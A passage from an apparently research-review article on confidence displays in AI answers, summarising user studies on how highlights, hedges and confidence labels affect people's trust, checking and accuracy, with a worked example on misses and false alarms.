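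For the second experiment, the researchers built the tool on the older GPT-3, which gave them access to token probabilities. One group of the 120 participants saw plain text. A second saw each measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red highlights. On the hard pair, 26% of those who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Accuracy was high in every group on the two easier pairs.

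The highlights helped by prompting people to check. Among people who asked for the whole comparison in one query, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question about the hard pair, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. On the easy pair, which came first, 5 of 24 with highlights did so.

However, Spatharioti and colleagues designed the experiment so that the highlights would be accurate. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the hard pair, so it was often wrong and unsure on that query but usually right and confident on the others. Asking about the hard pair again would also usually return the right figure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use accurate highlights when checking is easy, but it doesn't show how well they would do with ordinary highlights. Even in these conditions, more than 40% of people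 with highlights chose the wrong car.

Readers also tend to like highlights. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films, next to a Wikipedia paragraph they could check it against. The researchers wrote the answer, made about half of it wrong, and invented scores for how well each part matched the paragraph. Everyone saw the plain answer first and then six versions with scores. Two versions coloured every part from red to green, two highlighted only the low-scoring parts, and two added numbers. In each pair, one version scored phrases and the other scored single words.

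Average trust in the AI was 2.63 out of 7 for the plain answer and between 3.21 and 3.62 for the other versions. People found the answer easier to check when every phrase was coloured (4.74, up from 4.29). About 53% preferred scores for phrases and 27% preferred scores for words. More trust is not clearly an improvement when half the answer is wrong, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone found more errors.

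They also report that trust rose among the 87 people who had first rated the answer's accuracy at 4 or below, and fell among the 17 who had rated it higher. People may have adjusted their trust sensibly once they saw which errors the system had caught. The changes could also be a statistical effect, because people who give an unusually low or high rating tend to give a more average one the next time.

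Highlights can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight facts in their answers that came from the question. The highlights helped people who were short of time recognise correct answers, but also tended to make people think wrong answers were right. These highlights didn't mark confidence, but green ones that signal high confidence might have a similar effect.

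### Whole answers, reasoning steps or single words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how detailed a confidence display should be. They asked 192 people in the United States, most of them graduates and none working in medicine, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini had already answered four of the questions correctly and four wrongly. All participants read the same answers and could follow the links in them or search Google before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no confidence display, and the rest saw one of three.

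| Level of detail | Source of the scores | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Percentage stated by the model | Red bar |
| Reasoning steps | Percentages stated by the model for its main claim and each argument, then adjusted | Diagram linking the claim to arguments for and against it |
| Words | Token probabilities | Red shading, darker for less probable words |

The next table gives the results in percentages, except for people's confidence in their own answers, which they rated from 1 to 5.

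| Result | No display | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 73.0 |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Confidence in own answer | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often than people with no display. Their agreement was about six points higher both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, though the difference for wrong answers is 11 points according to other figures in the paper. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

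Accuracy could hardly have improved, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and the extra agreement with right answers was offset by extra agreement with wrong ones. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same increases in agreement would have made people four or five points more accurate, but no better at spotting its errors.

The diagram of reasoning steps instead reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link in 31.8% of trials, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no display, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often, although they agreed with it no more than the group without a display did. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

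A more favourable reading is that the diagram mostly prevented searches that people didn't need. People who saw it searched in 33.9% of trials when the AI was wrong but in only 15.7% when it was right, whereas the group without a display showed no significant difference. The link clicks follow the same pattern, but the separate rates for right and wrong answers don't fit the overall rate, so they add little support. Even if the diagram did direct people's searches well, it didn't make their answers more accurate.

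The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused any of these effects, because the source of the scores and the visual design also changed from level to level. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that, in practice, each level needs its own method and design. But people who saw the diagram may have checked less because it laid out the arguments neatly, regardless of the percentages in it. One of them did no checking because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. Token probabilities are also high for most words, so a mostly unshaded page may have looked reassuring. To isolate the effect of detail, researchers would need to use the same estimator and style of highlighting at every level.

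The study has two other limitations. The researchers did not choose answers with informative scores, and even a well-designed display can't help if its scores don't separate right from wrong. They also compared about ten outcomes across three displays, so one or two of the significant differences could be due to chance.

In an earlier experiment, highlighting uncertain words had a different effect. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school test and estimated quantities from images, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports that in the estimation task, fewer people fully adopted the AI's number when they saw the highlights. Overall, according to *PaperTrail* (2026), people relied less on wrong advice but often took longer, and they did not reliably get better at relying on the AI only when it was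 right. Highlighting therefore raised agreement with the AI in one experiment and lowered it in the other, and neither experiment shows that it reliably helped people tell good answers from bad ones.

### Confidence labels in everyday chatbots

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day. Some answers had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a label in a speech bubble, or source icons. Others had source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree", and some had no indicator.

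The researchers showed high- and low-confidence indicators equally often with right and wrong answers, so the indicators gave no information about which answers were right. People still rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The indicators therefore changed people's ratings about as much as the correctness of the answers did.

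Both effects were small. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But trust fell further on average among people shown high confidence (0.57 points) than among those shown low confidence (0.41). Participants only saw a screenshot and had no decision to make, so the indicators might matter more in ordinary use. Each indicator applied to the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would use a separate score for each claim.

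Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

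Scoring each claim separately would make readers less likely to take a score of 85% to mean "85% correct", because a single claim is harder to see as partly correct. It would not help readers who think a high score means the AI has verified the claim. One interviewee suggested bolding the doubtful parts and adding a note to fact-check them, which would at least tell readers what to do.

### Accurate and inaccurate hedges

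If people respond to marks whether or not they are informative, the benefit should depend on where the marks are placed. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, though the same problem arises with highlights. They used recordings of a game in which a person describes puzzle pieces and GPT-4.1 has to pick them out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI picks, only its reply.

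The researchers showed these conversations to 210 people in the United Kingdom. For each selected reply, participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and chose what they would do next, such as accepting the choice, undoing it or asking the AI to verify it. Each participant saw one version of the replies.

| Version | Right choices accepted (%) | Wrong choices accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
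| Original reply | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| With a description of the chosen piece | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| With a description and hedges only on errors | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| With a description and hedges based on the model's confidence | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| Original reply, with the AI's board visible | 64.8 | 30.1 |

With the original replies, people accepted right and wrong choices equally often. Describing the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong choices by about 21 points, and adding hedges only to wrong choices reduced it by another 21. The description, which people could compare with their own instruction, therefore helped about as much as the hedges.

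Poelitz and colleagues hedged about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones by consulting the correct answers, which a real system wouldn't have. People accepted 34% of these hedged errors, compared with 59% of the same errors when the reply had a description but no hedge.

To make a version that a developer could use, they had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. The table compares acceptance of the same choices in this version and in one without hedges.

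| AI's choice | Description only (%) | With the model's hedges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57 | 41 |
| Right, hedged | 87 | 49 |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56 | 62 |
| Right, not hedged | 69 | 72 |

The fall from 57% to 41% was not significant. There was a larger fall for right choices that the model had hedged, but the researchers treat that figure as descriptive. Overall, people were much worse at telling right choices from wrong ones than when the model hedged only its errors.

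These hedges were hardly better than random. About 69% of the hedged choices were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the choices in the human study. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 on the full set of recorded choices but only 0.50, which is chance level, on those in the study. Hedges based on a better confidence estimator might work much better.

The experiment also varied whole replies, each mainly about one choice, so it doesn't show whether readers would apply a hedge or highlight to one claim among several in the same answer. Participants reported what they would do in someone else's game, which may differ from what they would do in their own.

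### How misses and false alarms affect a reader

As an example with invented figures, suppose a reader sees 100 claims from an AI, 80 true and 20 false. Without a confidence display, the reader accepts 80% of true and false claims alike. Highlighting a claim lowers the chance that the reader accepts it to 40%.

Now suppose the display highlights 10 of the 20 false claims and 20 of the 80 true ones. The reader accepts 8 of the 20 highlighted true claims and 48 of the other 60, for a total of 56. The reader also accepts 4 of the 10 highlighted false claims and 8 of the other 10, for a total of 12.

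| Display and reader | True claims accepted (of 80) | False claims accepted (of 20) | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Highlights on all 20 false claims and no true ones | 64 | 8 | 89% |
| Highlights on 10 false and 20 true claims | 56 | 12 | 82% |
| Same highlights, but the reader checks each highlighted claim | 68 | 8 | 89% |

With imperfect highlights, the reader avoids four false claims but loses eight true ones. That may be worthwhile for claims about drug doses but not for claims about film credits. The display is twice as likely to highlight a false claim as a true one, but two thirds of its highlights are false alarms because there are four times as many true claims as false ones.

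The last row assumes the reader can check every highlighted claim and always judges it correctly. False alarms then take time to check, but they don't lead the reader to reject true claims. This may help explain why highlights worked so well in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, where people could check a number with one more query. The medical questions were harder to check, and some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants searched carefully and still answered wrongly.

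When people can't check everything, a display that ranks the doubtful passages may help more than one that labels every sentence. Mei and colleagues tested both designs on 18 people, who could make five checks on a long answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. One design labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed doubtful passages in order of priority and explained what might be wrong with each.

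With the sentence labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error. With U-Lens they used 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They also correctly judged 72.5% of the passages they checked, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference was not significant. The study did not compare either design with plain text, so it shows that ranking and explanation can improve on sentence labels, but not how much either design helps overall.

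### Do unmarked claims look truer?

If a system flags some claims as doubtful, readers may also assume that the unflagged ones have passed a check and believe them more. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) raise it in *Iffy-Or-Not* as a possible problem with their browser extension, which highlights faulty arguments in online comments.

Some extra trust in unmarked claims can be justified. In the worked example, the imperfect display leaves 70 claims unmarked, and 60 of them (86%) are true, compared with 80% of all claims. If the reader accepts 90% of unmarked claims instead of 80%, they accept 62 true claims and 13 false ones in total. Those 13 include nine of the ten errors the display missed, up from eight, but the reader still accepts fewer errors than with no display. If the display marked claims at random, unmarked claims would be no more reliable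 than the rest, and the extra trust would be a mistake.

No published study appears to have shown the implied truth effect between claims in an AI answer. Poelitz and colleagues found mixed results. When hedges were based on the model's confidence, people accepted 62% of the unhedged errors, up from 56%, but the researchers do not report a separate test of this difference. When hedges appeared only on errors, acceptance of the unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. Those hedges seem to have made people warier of the AI in general, as first-person hedges may have done in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

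Other evidence is less direct. One of Mei and colleagues' participants admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, so readers could overlook errors that a display fails to mark, even if the display doesn't make those errors more believable. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants may have agreed more with the AI because the unshaded words reassured them, but the researchers did not ask how much people believed each part of an answer.

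Marking a claim as uncertain can increase belief in it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which belief in false news headlines rose by 9.12% when ChatGPT labelled them "unsure". Readers may have expected ChatGPT to call false headlines false, and so taken "unsure" as mild support. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75% when ChatGPT wrongly called them false. The headlines in both comparisons had labels, so neither result is an implied truth effect.

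If the effect occurs in AI answers, readers could misjudge claims that have little evidence even when the display accurately shows the model's confidence. In the caffeine answer, a display might mark the pill claim but not the gene claim, because the model is confident in the gene claim. An athlete could then think the gene claim is as well established as the receptor claim, and trust it more than if the answer had no display.
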